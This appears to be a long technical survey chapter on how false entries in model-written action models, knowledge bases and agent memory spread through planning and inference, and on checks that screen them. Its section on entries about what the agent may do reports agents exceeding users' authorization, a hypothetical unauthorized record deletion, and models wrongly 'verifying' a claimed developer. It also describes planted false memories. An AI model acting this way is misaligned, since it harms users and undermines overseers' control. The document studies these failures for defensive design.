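A false effect may go unnoticed without making any action fail. Suppose the model wrongly adds `(weighed ?b)` to the effects of lifting a block. If the goal is to weigh every block, the planner has the robot lift each one and put it down again, then treats the goal as achieved. The next plan will start from a state that lists the blocks as weighed, although they were not.

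Designers can avoid these errors by writing the action model themselves instead of having a language model write it. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot planner in which designers define the preconditions and effects of nine actions. A language model proposes plans, and software checks and repairs them against those definitions. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the success rate on single household tasks rose from 41.2 to 91.8 percent. This approach works only where designers know the actions in advance.

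### Why a wrong action model can pass

A parser checks whether a file is well-formed, and a planner checks whether some sequence of actions reaches the goal according to the file. Neither compares the file with the world, so both can accept a wrong action model. Leaving out a precondition can even help an action model pass the planner's check, because the action is then possible in more states.

In *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025) tested how well Gemini 2.0 Flash could translate 2,270 planning tasks from English into PDDL and HDDL. HDDL is a language for hierarchical task networks (HTNs), in which methods break large tasks into smaller ones.

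| Stage reached | PDDL | HDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Parser extracted every part | 757 (33%) | 903 (40%) |
| Planner could load the files | 461 (20%) | 30 (1.3%) |
| Planner found a plan | 401 (17.7%) | 17 (0.75%) |

The low success rates come from an early 2025 model and a single set of templates, so they are weak evidence about current models. The more lasting problem is that the researchers could not tell how many of the 401 solvable PDDL models were correct. In their example, an HDDL method for moving a block to the table omits the step of unstacking it. The planner accepts the method and finds a plan, but the plan is probably incomplete.

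Comparing the plan with a reference plan does not reliably show whether the model is correct, because a correct model may lead to a different but equally good plan, and a wrong model may produce the reference plan by luck. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same risk in their own experiments, although they found no such case in the 20 samples they inspected by hand.

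*SPAR* (2025), which concerns domains for flying robots, tests a generated domain against the true one by running plans from each in the other. Running the generated domain's plans in the true domain can expose missing preconditions and false effects, while running the true domain's plans in the generated one can expose extra preconditions. A missing effect may show up in either test. This method requires the true domain, which an agent in a new environment does not have.

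### How accurate model-written domains are

Similarity to a correct file is a poor guide to whether a generated PDDL domain is correct. The benchmark *Text2World* (2025) compares generated domains with correct ones, both as text and part by part. In the results *Agent2World* (2025) reports for this benchmark, generating the domain directly gave the highest textual similarity, 82.8 out of 100, but only 45.5 percent of those domains passed a standard validator. A wrong domain can score high on similarity because a small edit can change its meaning. For example, deleting one `not` from `pick-up` hardly changes the text but reverses an effect.

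Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher tested whether a language model can repair a faulty domain, which is closer to an agent's needs. They used 12 domains with randomly added or deleted preconditions and effects. Each came with plans that should work and plans that should fail at a particular step. In one condition, the model received only the faulty domain and had to infer the intended meaning from names such as `pick-up`. In the other, it also received the test plans. The baseline was a symbolic program that searches for the smallest set of changes that makes the domain pass every test.

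The F1 score in the table combines the share of proposed changes that were right with the share of needed changes that the method found. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | F1 | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic program | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| GLM 5.2, domain only | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, domain and tests | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The symbolic program passed every test by design, but on average it found only 41 percent of the needed changes. Several repairs can satisfy the same tests, and the program does not use the names that would help to choose between them. An action model can thus pass all its tests and still contain errors that will show up in later tasks.

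The language models were better at recovering the intended meaning but could not guarantee that the result worked. On one domain, GLM 5.2 passed only 6 percent of the tests. The two approaches have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to have the language model suggest likely repairs and the symbolic program enforce the tests. The only closed model in the study was the old GPT-4o, and the strongest closed models of 2026 might well score higher.

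### Learning from failed actions

An agent that can act can also use feedback from its environment as evidence. Zhu, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced PSALM, an early system that does this, in *Language Models Can Infer Action Semantics for Symbolic Planners from Environment Feedback*. PSALM starts with the names and parameters of the actions, the available predicates and one problem to solve, and has to work out the actions' preconditions and effects.

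In each round, a language model proposes a sequence of actions, often extending a partial plan from the planner. A simulator executes the sequence until an action fails or the sequence ends. It returns the changes in state and, after a failure, an error message that names an unsatisfied precondition. The language model and a rule-based generator then both predict the preconditions and effects of the actions. The generator reads preconditions from the error message and effects from the changes in state.

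PSALM keeps a belief *p* for each predicted statement, such as "`pick-up` requires `(clear ?b)`". Let *x* be 1 if the current round's predictions include the statement and 0 if they do not. The updated belief *p′* is:

```
if p = 0:    p′ = x
otherwise:   p′ = γp + (1 − γ)x
```

The decay factor γ is 0.8 for a statement that only the language model has predicted. If the model proposes a statement once and never repeats it, belief in it starts at 1, falls to 0.8 and then 0.64 over the next two rounds, and is about 0.11 after ten. Once the rule-based generator predicts a statement from what PSALM has observed, γ becomes 1 and belief in it stops decaying.

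The planner cannot use these beliefs directly, because a PDDL file either contains a condition or does not. PSALM therefore samples a new domain file in each round, including each statement with probability *p*. If the planner finds a plan that reaches the goal in the simulator, learning ends.

This procedure can handle all four types of error. An error message exposes a missing precondition, and a change in state exposes a missing effect. A false effect does not appear among the observed changes, so the model should stop predicting it, and the belief in it decays. Forgetting matters most for an extra precondition, because no error message will report one. As the belief decays, more of the sampled domain files omit the condition, and the planner can try the action without it.

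Zhu and colleagues tested PSALM with GPT-4-Turbo on seven domains from planning competitions. When GPT-4-Turbo wrote the domains in one attempt, it recovered between 41 and 70 percent of the true conditions. Plans based on these attempts succeeded 5 percent of the time in one domain and never in the other six. PSALM recovered all the conditions and solved every test problem. In a further experiment on one domain, the model guessed all the conditions from the action names before any acting. This slowed PSALM down because it needed extra attempts to remove the wrong guesses.

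Acting corrects only the parts of an action model that the agent's tasks use. PSALM's main experiments used training problems that required every action. When PSALM started with an easier problem in a warehouse domain, it reached the goal with only 78.9 percent of the conditions. A second problem brought this to 81.6 percent, and a third supplied the rest. Zhu and colleagues consider this partial learning an advantage because the agent can learn the rest when it needs it. That is reasonable when a failed action does no harm. PSALM could reset the simulator after every failure, but an agent that left the allergy condition out of `may_give` might discover the omission only after giving Ana something she is allergic to.

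### When the agent has to guess why an action failed

Real environments rarely return an error message that names the missing precondition, and without these messages PSALM succeeded only in very simple domains. Its successor, *PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025), works from images and has a language model predict why an action failed. PSALM-V also has to write its own problem file, so a failure may come from a false fact about the initial state instead of a false precondition. A language model examines each failure and decides whether to correct the problem file first.

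The new update formula includes a penalty for contradiction. Let *y* be 1 if the current round predicts the opposite of the statement, and 0 otherwise:

```
if p = 0:    p′ = max(x − αy, 0)
otherwise:   p′ = max(βp + (1 − β)x − α(1 − β)y, 0)
```

The paper prints "min" where "max" must be meant, since a minimum would keep every belief at or below zero. The forgetting factor β is 0.8 and the penalty α is 0.7. If belief in a statement starts at 1 and every round contradicts it, the belief reaches zero in four rounds, whereas ordinary forgetting would leave it at 0.41. Belief in every statement decays, which makes sense because the explanations of failures now come from a language model too.

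On ALFRED, a simulation of household tasks, PSALM-V's action models had an F1 score of 91 out of 100, and it completed 74 percent of tasks. Action models that Claude 3.7 wrote in one attempt scored 76, but plans based on them never succeeded. A mostly correct action model can be useless because a plan fails if one of its steps depends on an error. With a real robot arm and colored blocks, PSALM-V recovered the whole action model in an average of 9.3 steps. PSALM-V achieved only 66.7 percent of the goals, partly because the arm sometimes put a block in the wrong place.

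Performance depends heavily on explaining failures correctly. Without predicted error messages, the F1 score on ALFRED fell from 91 to 64, and without checks on the problem file it fell to 65. On a tenth of the ALFRED data, replacing GPT-4o with the weaker Qwen2.5-72B only for those checks reduced the score from 83 to 34. If the agent attributes a failure to the wrong file, it may change a true entry and keep the false one.

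False facts easily get into problem files because PDDL cannot express probabilities. Huang and colleagues gave models statistics about a maze, such as that one room lies west of another 83 percent of the time. When told to fill gaps with assumptions, the models often wrote such connections into the problem file as plain facts, especially the more probable ones. Because the statistics were accurate, this took about 40 percent fewer model calls than a cautious strategy that used only observed facts, but it also led to more failed attempts. The researchers did not test inaccurate statistics, which would presumably have caused many more failures.

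### Pruning rules against experience

An agent can also use its experience to decide which rules to keep. In *WALL-E 2.0*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) have a language model predict whether each action in a game will succeed, then compare the predictions with what happened. The model proposes rules from recent experience and translates them into Python functions. One such rule might be that making an item fails if no table is nearby. When a rule's conditions hold, the rule's prediction overrides the model's.

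To limit the number of rules, the system first keeps the rule that corrects the most of the model's wrong predictions. It then keeps the rule that corrects the most of those remaining, and repeats this step until it reaches a limit or no rule corrects any more of them.

In Mars, a game similar to Minecraft that changes familiar rules, the share of wrong predictions that the rules corrected rose from 0 to 92.3 percent, and the agent's average reward rose from 3.6 to 6.7. This is good evidence that the rules help overall, but the selection formula counts only the errors that a rule corrects, not those it introduces. A rule that corrects ten wrong predictions but makes twenty right ones wrong would rank above a rule that corrects nine and introduces no errors.

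The agent may discover some of the wrong predictions through later experience. If a rule wrongly predicts that an action will succeed, the agent tries it, fails, and uses the failure in the next round of learning. If a rule wrongly predicts failure, the agent looks for another action and tries the forbidden one only if it runs out of attempts to replan. Such a rule works like an extra precondition, and the agent may never collect evidence against it.

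## What logical inference does with a false entry

Valid inference guarantees a true conclusion only when every premise is true. If a chain of reasoning includes a false entry, its conclusion may be true or false, and further valid steps cannot restore the guarantee. Later rules cannot account for the doubt either, because a derived conclusion such as `may_give(ana, amoxicillin)` does not record how reliable its premises are.

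### The chance that every premise is true

If each entry is true with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the *n* entries that support a conclusion are all true with probability *p*ⁿ. The two values of *p* below are the human-checked accuracy of GPTKB 2.0 and the approximate accuracy of its predecessor.

| Entries used | *p* = 0.945 | *p* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
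| 5 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.06 |

When an inference uses five entries, there is a one in four chance that at least one of them is false, even with the better store. The table shows the chance that every premise is true. The chance that the conclusion is true is higher, because an agent can reach a true conclusion from a false premise. For example, Ana may well be able to take a drug that the agent permitted because of a false entry.

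Errors are rarely independent. A bad match between two people with the same name can make five facts false at once. If five entries with *p* = 0.945 were always true together or false together, the chance that all five are true would be 0.945 instead of 0.75. If their errors never coincided, it would be 0.725, the lowest value the Suppes–Adams theorem allows (1 − 5 × 0.055). Errors with a common cause therefore do less harm to a single chain of reasoning than the table suggests, but they do more harm to an agent that looks for agreement between entries, because the false entries tend to agree with each other.

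An agent that keeps probabilities can calculate how well its entries support a conclusion, but small errors in those probabilities grow as it combines them. *Analytica* (2026), which describes a system for reasoning with degrees of truth, points out that "and" is most sensitive to noise when its inputs are close to one. If an agent assumes that its entries are 95 percent reliable and the real figure is 90, it will calculate the support for a five-premise conclusion as 0.77 instead of 0.59.

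### One entry, many conclusions

The false class of amoxicillin is a single entry, but the reasoner uses it for every patient with a prescription. Anyone with a recorded penicillin allergy and no macrolide allergy now gets permission. Other rules may use the entry too. Many stores have a rule that passes the properties of a class to its members:

```
has(D,X) :- in_class(D,C), has(C,X).
```

If the store lists 100 properties of macrolides, amoxicillin acquires all of them, including warnings about interactions that it does not have.

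Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, study how errors spread in systems that ask a language model yes/no questions and skip any question that earlier answers settle. When *k* rules share one false premise and their other premises are true, accepting the false premise produces *k* + 1 wrong facts. The resulting facts can still be logically consistent, in which case a consistency check would not detect the error.

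The average cost is lower if the questions come in random order, because correct answers often rule out the false premise before the system asks about it. For rules with *s* premises each, the mean number of wrong facts is approximately

Γ(1 + 1/*s*) · *k*^(1 − 1/*s*)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For 100 rules with two premises each, this comes to about nine wrong facts instead of 101. Rules with a single premise do better still. A wrong answer that would change *k* facts gets through with probability 1/*k*, so it costs one fact on average. An agent that fills gaps on demand gets little of this protection, since it commits the premise first and derives the rest. For such an agent, *k* + 1 is the more realistic figure.

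These averages assume independent errors, but a real model's errors may be distributed differently. Gui and Shen also used a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge whether pairs of citation records referred to the same paper, starting with the most similar pairs. Each wrong answer led, on average, to 0.85 wrong pairs in the final result. When they scattered the same number of errors at random within each group of records, the figure rose to 3.48. The model had made few mistakes on the very similar pairs it judged first, and most later inferences depended on those answers.

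In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) built a medication-safety knowledge base in which their reasoner derived 712 statements from 228 asserted ones. The reasoner flagged 92 contradictions that corresponded to significant medical errors, such as the conclusions that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma.

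*Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding* (2026) describes how mistaking a sister for a cousin early on can ruin longer chains of kinship reasoning. To help the search, the paper's system adds the inverse of every relation it extracts, so it presumably records each misreading twice.

### Adding the true class

Suppose a pharmacist notices that the store doesn't list amoxicillin as a penicillin and adds `in_class(amoxicillin, penicillins)` without removing the false entry. The reasoner still permits the drug, because the rule requires only one class to which Ana has no recorded allergy. The search fails with penicillins, then succeeds with macrolides.

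A different rule would have let the true entry block the permission:

```
conflict(P,D) :- in_class(D,C), allergic(P,C).
may_give(P,D) :- prescribed(P,D), in_class(D,C), not conflict(P,D).
```

Now a conflict with any class is enough to withhold the drug. As a result, a false class can also lead the agent to withhold a safe drug, in this case from patients with a macrolide allergy. That is usually the better error to make, but the designer has to choose it when writing the rule.

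The store also has a constraint that no drug may have two classes, and amoxicillin now violates it. What happens next depends on the reasoner. A plain Prolog program has no built-in check for such constraints, so it goes on permitting the drug. In classical logic, the two classes and the constraint together make it possible to derive anything at all:

1. Amoxicillin is a macrolide (the false entry).
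2. Amoxicillin is not a macrolide (from the true entry and the constraint).
3. Amoxicillin is a macrolide, or Ana may have morphine (from 1, since "A or B" is true whenever A is).
4. Ana may have morphine (from 2 and 3).

The error has nothing to do with morphine, and the same steps would also prove that Ana may not have it. Logicians call this explosion. Some logics block it, but in a classical reasoner a contradiction about one drug makes every statement provable, so the reasoner's answers are worthless.

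Answer-set programming, a form of logic programming, handles the conflict differently. The solver looks for sets of conclusions that satisfy every rule and constraint. When amoxicillin has two classes, no set does, so the solver reports that the program has no solution. This stops Ana's dose, but it also blocks every other conclusion about any patient.

Losing all the answers is inconvenient, but somebody will notice. The earlier case is more dangerous because the false class was the only one on record and satisfied the constraint, so the error could go unnoticed.

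### Permissions from missing entries

The condition `not allergic(P,C)` holds whenever the store has no matching allergy. If a model overlooks the allergy in Ana's chart, she therefore loses protection from all penicillins. This is worse for her than an invented class for amoxicillin, which removes her protection from that drug only.

Defaults can also reverse the effect of an error. Suppose a model hallucinates a penicillin allergy for another patient, Ben. The reasoner withholds amoxicillin, which seems cautious, but if another rule prescribes a stronger antibiotic whenever amoxicillin is not permitted, the false allergy causes Ben to be prescribed the stronger drug. Designers cannot assume that an extra allergy is always harmless, because each "not" in the chain of rules turns a missing conclusion into a new one.

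A designer could require positive evidence by replacing `not allergic(P,C)` with `tolerates(P,C)`. The agent would then withhold the drug when the entry is missing. But it would need many more entries, and if a language model supplies them, the model may hallucinate `tolerates(ana, penicillins)`. Requiring evidence protects against gaps only if the model is less likely to hallucinate the evidence than the permission to give the drug.

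### Entries about what the agent may do

Some entries describe the agent's own instructions. Consider a company assistant with this rule:

```
may_run(A) :- requested(A), authorized(A).
```

A manager writes, "Please delete the old records once legal has signed off." The model leaves out the condition about legal, and the agent commits `authorized(delete_records)`. The reasoner then permits the deletion whether or not legal has signed off.

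With the false class of amoxicillin, the agent has the right policy and a wrong fact about a drug, but the false authorization leads it to exceed the limits set for it while concluding that it stayed within them. The second error is also harder to discover, because no reference book lists what the manager allowed, and the only way to check is to read the original message. The deletion will probably succeed without an error message, and it may destroy the records needed to undo it.

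*Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) uses the term "hallucination-to-action conversion" for cases where an unsupported claim satisfies, replaces or hides a precondition and thereby changes what the agent does. For example, an invented recipient in a payment instruction matters, whereas an invented object in an image caption may not. Much of the paper concerns attackers, but the definition also covers a model's unprompted mistakes.

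Models can be poor judges of authority. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), models first said that they could not authenticate a user who claimed to be their developer. When the user asked for a test, they wrote the questions, graded the answers and returned "Verified". The paper warns against letting applications turn such judgments into authenticated state or permission to use tools. An agent that committed the result as `role(user, developer)` would be turning the model's judgment into authenticated state.

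Agents also overstep without being tricked. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents exceeded the user's authorization in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. More reasoning effort made no significant difference overall, and completing the task did not indicate that the agent had stayed within its authority. The 19.2 percent figure is not an error rate for stored permissions, since an agent can overstep even when its record of the user's wishes is correct.

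Missing entries also affect what the agent does. With the rule above, a missing authorization leads to a refusal, which the user can correct. If the designer had instead listed prohibitions and permitted any action that is `not forbidden(A)`, one missing prohibition would be enough to permit the deletion. False entries about past communication have similar effects. An agent that stores `informed(doctor, rash)` when nobody has told the doctor has no reason to send the warning.

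### Corrupting a graph on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of false entries by damaging a correct store and repeating their queries. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *NGDBench* with graphs of financial transactions, a social network and biomedical knowledge. By default, their software removes 10 percent of the links, adds 15 percent false ones and gives 20 percent the wrong relation. It also changes 20 percent of the entity types and 25 percent of the attributes, such as names and amounts. They ran exact, correctly written queries on both versions of each graph, so all the differences in the answers came from the data.

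| Graph | Match with the true answers (F1) | Median error in numerical results |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.47 | 4% |
| Social network | 0.91 | 36% |
| Biomedicine | 0.79 | 20% |

The first column covers queries that return lists of items, where a score of 1 would mean no damage. The second covers calculations such as counts, sums and averages. The finance graph had the worst results on list queries and the best on calculations, so a single measure of damage could easily mislead.

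The scores also depend on the choice of queries, because the researchers deliberately drew some from damaged regions and some from clean ones. The experiment combined several kinds of damage, so it cannot show how much the false links contributed. It does show that a perfect query engine offers no protection against bad data. On the finance graph, the best language model scored 0.46 when it wrote the queries itself, almost the same as the correct queries scored. A better model could hardly have improved on that without some way to detect the bad data.

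The effect of false entries depends on where they are as well as how many there are. In *Don't Worry About Quality*, Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered between 10 and 50 percent of the triples in graphs used to answer questions, for example changing Marie Curie's birthplace to Paris and making Mary Shelley the child of her own son. Existing methods' answers generally got worse faster when the researchers concentrated the changes around the entities in the question than when they spread them over the whole graph. Their own system remained nearly stable, largely because it returns to the source text when the graph gives no clear answer, which a reasoner that has only the graph cannot do.

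*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Replacing every triple that was not on the path to the answer changed the F1 score by 0.003, which is well within chance. The answers came from language models, which may have already known some of them. Irrelevant facts should affect a logic engine no more than this if its rules contain no "not". A closed-world rule makes it harder to tell which entries are irrelevant, because one false allergy anywhere in Ana's record can change the result.

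### Right answers from false entries

A false entry does not always produce a wrong answer. If a tenth of patients have a penicillin allergy, an agent whose knowledge base puts amoxicillin in the wrong drug class will still be right to permit it for most of the other nine tenths. A developer who tests the agent on a handful of patients could easily conclude that the class is correct.

*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compares two neural networks on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships. One was trained on the puzzles with Scallop, and the other was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, used without further training. Each network extracts the relationships from a short story, and a program combines them to answer a question. In one story, Gemini extracted the correct relationships, but the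 program's rules were too limited to reach an answer. The trained network produced the false relationship "Benjamin is the son of Timothy", from which the program derived the right answer.

This can happen because Scallop's network learned from final answers, without labels showing which relationships were correct. If a false relationship led the program to the right answer, training rewarded it. The researchers call this symbol hallucination.

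They then looked at the puzzles that the trained version got right and the Gemini version got wrong. The trained network had not extracted the true relationships in any of these CLUTRR cases. Its extractions were correct in 14 percent of such cases in a similar test with images of simple objects, and in 16 percent in one with photographs of leaves, where people judged the features. These cases were selected, so the figures do not apply to right answers in general. On CLUTRR as a whole, the trained version was 39 percentage points less accurate than the Gemini version.

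An agent that keeps whatever leads to success can also keep false entries. If it wrongly stores Benjamin as Timothy's son because that entry led to a right answer, it may answer the next question, about Timothy's grandchildren, incorrectly. Checking results can expose a false entry when the answer is wrong, but a right answer is weak evidence for the entries behind it unless a false entry would have made the answer wrong.

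### Repetition that looks like confirmation

Many agents show stored entries to their language model when they ask it for something new. A false entry can then return to the store as apparent evidence for itself. Suppose the drug is obscure and the model knows little about it. The agent includes the drug's false class in a prompt about Ana's treatment, and the model repeats the class in its reply. The extraction step commits it again with a new date. The store now has two records that agree, although the second is only a copy of the first.

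An agent that counts copies of a record as independent evidence becomes much too confident. Suppose a statement starts with even odds of being true, and the agent assumes each record is independent and right three times out of four. One record gives a probability of 0.75, two give 0.90 and three give 0.96. If the later records are copies of the first, the probability should stay at 0.75.

Several recent papers describe parts of this loop. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), a driving agent retrieves flawed records of earlier runs as examples. These influence the new run, which the agent may then store. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes error propagation, where a stored error affects behavior, from error reproduction, where it influences a new entry. It adds that errors do not necessarily grow with each round. *KEEPER* (2026) describes a similar problem in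 agents that repeatedly rewrite a summary of what they know, where false claims in the old version can survive into the new one.

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a model relies on a false record. They planted 133 plausible but false values in an assistant's memory of conversations, then let it continue to merge and update its records. As a control, they reordered the sentences in the same records without changing any facts. The assistant answered 45 percent of the affected questions wrongly, compared with 2 percent in the control. Of the wrong answers, 97 percent quoted a record containing the false value, so checking for a source in memory would not have caught those errors.

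The false value raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other record in memory contained the correct fact, but by only 10 points when one did. A feedback loop can remove this protection by copying the same error into the other records. Jiang and colleagues planted one error at a time, so they did not test this directly.

The model was also asked to look for faults in its own memory. When it wasn't told that an answer was wrong, it found no problem in two thirds of the cases with a planted false value. When it was told, it mostly attributed the error to misreading the records, because the record appeared to support the answer. If every record and every earlier version contains the same false value, a check against memory will pass, and finding the error will probably require evidence from outside the store.

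## Checks made before an entry is admitted

The best time to look for outside evidence about an entry is before the first copy goes into the store. An admission check is a test that a candidate entry must pass before the agent stores it. The table lists the usual checks, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | Compares the entry with | Catches | Lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | the grammar of the formal language | malformed statements | any well-formed falsehood |
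| Types and ontology | declared names, types and relations | unknown names, objects of the wrong type | a wrong object of the right type |
| Consistency | the entries and constraints in the store | clashes with what is there | falsehoods on which the store has no information |
| Source support | the text the entry came from | invented or altered details | errors in the text itself |
| Independent agreement | other sources | one source's private errors | errors that the sources share |
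| Outside confirmation | a tool, a sensor or a person | errors that a lookup or observation can settle | faulty readings and mistranslated results |

If the store has no class for amoxicillin, the false entry `in_class(amoxicillin, macrolides)` passes the checks on syntax, types and consistency.

### Syntax, types and ontology

A syntax check runs a parser over the model's output. It rejects output with a missing bracket or a stray sentence of explanation, but an entry with a false class still parses.

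A type check also needs declarations. If the designer has declared that `in_class` relates a drug to a drug class, and has listed the permitted names for both, the check rejects `in_class(ana, macrolides)` because Ana is not a drug. It also catches the mistranslated allergy `allergic(ana, penicillin)`, because the list of classes contains only the plural, `penicillins`. The false entry `in_class(amoxicillin, macrolides)` passes, since amoxicillin is a drug and macrolides are a class.

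For knowledge graphs, designers often state such requirements in SHACL, a standard language for constraints on graph data. *OntoLogX* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to turn cybersecurity logs into graphs, then checks them this way. The system returns any violations to the model for correction, over several rounds if necessary. If no version passes, it outputs an empty graph, which loses the information but keeps invalid data out of the store.

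SHACL can also test whether a graph is complete. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) applies such tests to a catalogue of machine-learning models that simulate atoms. In one case, a second language model used the validator's report and the original sources to add a missing link between a catalogued model and its training data. Rerunning the validator confirmed that the violation was gone.

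A completeness test can favor a hallucinated fact over a missing one. If every drug must have exactly one class, the validator reports a fault for amoxicillin until somebody adds a class, even a wrong one such as `macrolides`. A repair model is less likely to make this mistake when given the sources than when answering from memory, but the validator accepts the answer either way.

### Consistency with the store

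A consistency check adds the candidate entry to a temporary copy of the store, runs the reasoner, and rejects the entry if a constraint fails. How much it catches depends on what the store already contains. If the store has no class for amoxicillin, the false entry that amoxicillin is a macrolide doesn't violate the constraint that each drug has only one class. The check would reject that entry if a chemist had already recorded that amoxicillin contains a beta-lactam ring and that no macrolide does.

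*Agentic System with Modal Logic for Autonomous Diagnostics* (Sulc and Hellert, 2025) uses expert knowledge to diagnose faults in a simulated particle accelerator. The language model picks the suspect system from a fixed list, and ordinary code turns its choice into a proposition, so the model does not write any logic itself. The agent tests the proposition against the experts' axioms. One of these requires that a fault in the klystron, an amplifier, always comes with a fault in radio-frequency power. If the model proposes that one fault caused another, the agent also consults a description of the machine's layout to confirm that the two parts are connected.

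The agent diagnosed all three test scenarios correctly. However, the model's hypothesis seems to have been right each time, so the tests show that the checks accept true hypotheses, but not that they reject false ones. Sulc and Hellert expected the klystron axiom to block a diagnosis that reversed cause and effect. As printed, the axiom holds whenever both faults are on record, regardless of which caused the other.

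### The order effect

Suppose the agent commits the false class on Monday, and a pharmacist submits `in_class(amoxicillin, penicillins)` on Tuesday. The consistency check rejects the pharmacist's entry because amoxicillin would then have two classes. The check cannot determine which class is right, so it keeps whichever was entered first. It would have rejected the false class if the pharmacist's entry had arrived first.

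In this situation the check does harm. It keeps the store consistent by rejecting the pharmacist's entry, so the reasoner continues to permit amoxicillin for Ana. If the entry had been admitted, the store would have become contradictory, and with an answer-set solver somebody would have noticed.

Some systems follow the opposite policy. MemStrata, a memory layer described in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), compares each new triple with the active one for the same subject and relation. If the objects differ, the new triple replaces the old one, which stays on file with an end date. This suits facts that change, such as a person's home city, but for facts that do not, such as a drug's class, it would let a later hallucination replace a correct entry. If one true and one false statement arrive in random order, each policy leaves the true one active half the time. A safer response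 to a conflict is to treat both entries as suspect and look for better evidence.

Tests of consistency checks can hide the order effect. In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) have a language model rate several times how well a candidate fact is supported, and admit the fact if the average rating is high enough. In their tests on real conversations, they first placed the true version of every tested fact in the agent's memory, which the gate searched for support. They then gave the gate a true and a false restatement of each fact.

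On long conversations, the published rates imply that the gate admitted 29 of 50 true restatements and 15 of 50 false ones. On shorter conversations, it admitted 38 of 41 true ones and 22 of 41 false ones. The test used Qwen2.5-32B, an older model, and a stronger one would probably do better. But the true versions were always in memory first, which favored them. If the false versions had been there first, the same comparison would presumably have counted against the true ones.

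The gate did far better on synthetic cases where it could compare each candidate with a short source text. It admitted every true fact, and only 1.2 percent of what it admitted was false. Zhang and Li treat this as an upper bound, because the texts were unambiguous and the errors were easy to spot.

### Support in a source text

A support check tests a candidate entry against the passage it came from. When a model answers from memory there is no passage, so an agent that requires one must either reject `in_class(amoxicillin, macrolides)` or find a text about the drug. This is the first check in the sequence that can keep out the false drug class when the store is otherwise empty.

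The simplest check needs no second model. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes a rule engine, FrameX, whose language model has to supply a quotation with each proposed fact. A program tests whether the quotation occurs word for word in the source and whether the proposed value occurs in the quotation. Rules then decide whether to accept the fact. FrameX also records the model's confidence as a number, but the rules do not accept a fact on confidence alone.

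These tests catch invented quotations and altered values, but they do not check whether the quotation supports the entry. Suppose a guideline contains the sentence "Patients who cannot take amoxicillin may receive a macrolide." A model could wrongly cite it as evidence that amoxicillin is a macrolide. The quotation is genuine and contains the word "macrolide," so the false entry passes both tests.

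Joshi (2026), in *Eywa*, describes a memory system with a more thorough check. Eywa first stores the user's words unaltered. A program then marks dates, amounts, names, web addresses and similar details in them, without using a language model. When a model later proposes a fact, the fact has to pass four tests:

- **Support.** Its wording overlaps sufficiently with the stored passage.
- **Hard values.** Any dates, amounts, identifiers or quoted strings match the passage.
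- **Subject.** The person or thing it describes appears in the passage or among the known entities.
- **Negation and uncertainty.** A "not" or a "maybe" in the passage survives in the fact.

In an audit, Eywa rejected 11 of 132 candidate facts, or about 8 percent, mostly because the wording overlapped too little or the model had invented a hard value. This rate does not show how many of the 11 were true or how many of the other 121 were false. About two thirds of the candidates contained no hard value, so their admission depended on the looser tests. The misread guideline sentence might well pass all four tests, since it mentions both amoxicillin and macrolides and contains no dates or amounts.

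Even a perfect support check would show only that the source makes the claim. Joshi acknowledges that if a user says something false or sarcastic, Eywa can record where the claim came from but cannot determine whether it is true.

### A second reader and corroboration in ODKE+

A language model can compare meanings, which word matching cannot do. Apple has used one this way since May 2025 in a system that extracts facts from web pages, mainly Wikipedia, for a large knowledge graph. *ODKE+* (Khorshidi, Nikfarjam et al., 2025) describes how the system works.

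When a page changes, the system retrieves it and selects the relations that apply to its subject. For a physician, these include date of birth, education and spouse. A language model receives the page and the relations, with instructions to extract only facts stated explicitly on the page and to add nothing from memory. A second model, the Grounder, then checks each triple separately. In the published example, it receives the infobox for a doctor named Felton Ross and the claim that he was born on May 9, 1927, and must answer only "True" or "False". The system drops any fact that the Grounder does not confirm.

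The remaining facts go to a component called the Corroborator, which converts dates and units to a standard form, merges equivalent values, and ranks the values that compete for the same relation. The ranking depends on each value's frequency across the sources, the extraction method, the extractor's confidence, and the amount of supporting detail.

The Grounder reduced hallucinated extractions by 35 percent, so about two thirds of them got past it. Precision rose from 91 percent in the language model's raw output to 98.8 percent after ranking. Khorshidi and colleagues credit corroboration with this gain, but part of it may come from the Grounder, because the comparison starts from raw output. People audit about 2,000 random triples every week, and the system has to stay at or above 95 percent to remain in production.

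These results are strong for a system that has extracted 19 million facts, but at 98.8 percent precision about 228,000 of those facts would be false. The task is also fairly easy, because the facts are public, explicit and limited to 195 relations. An agent that extracts a patient's history from a conversation has no second page to check the facts against.

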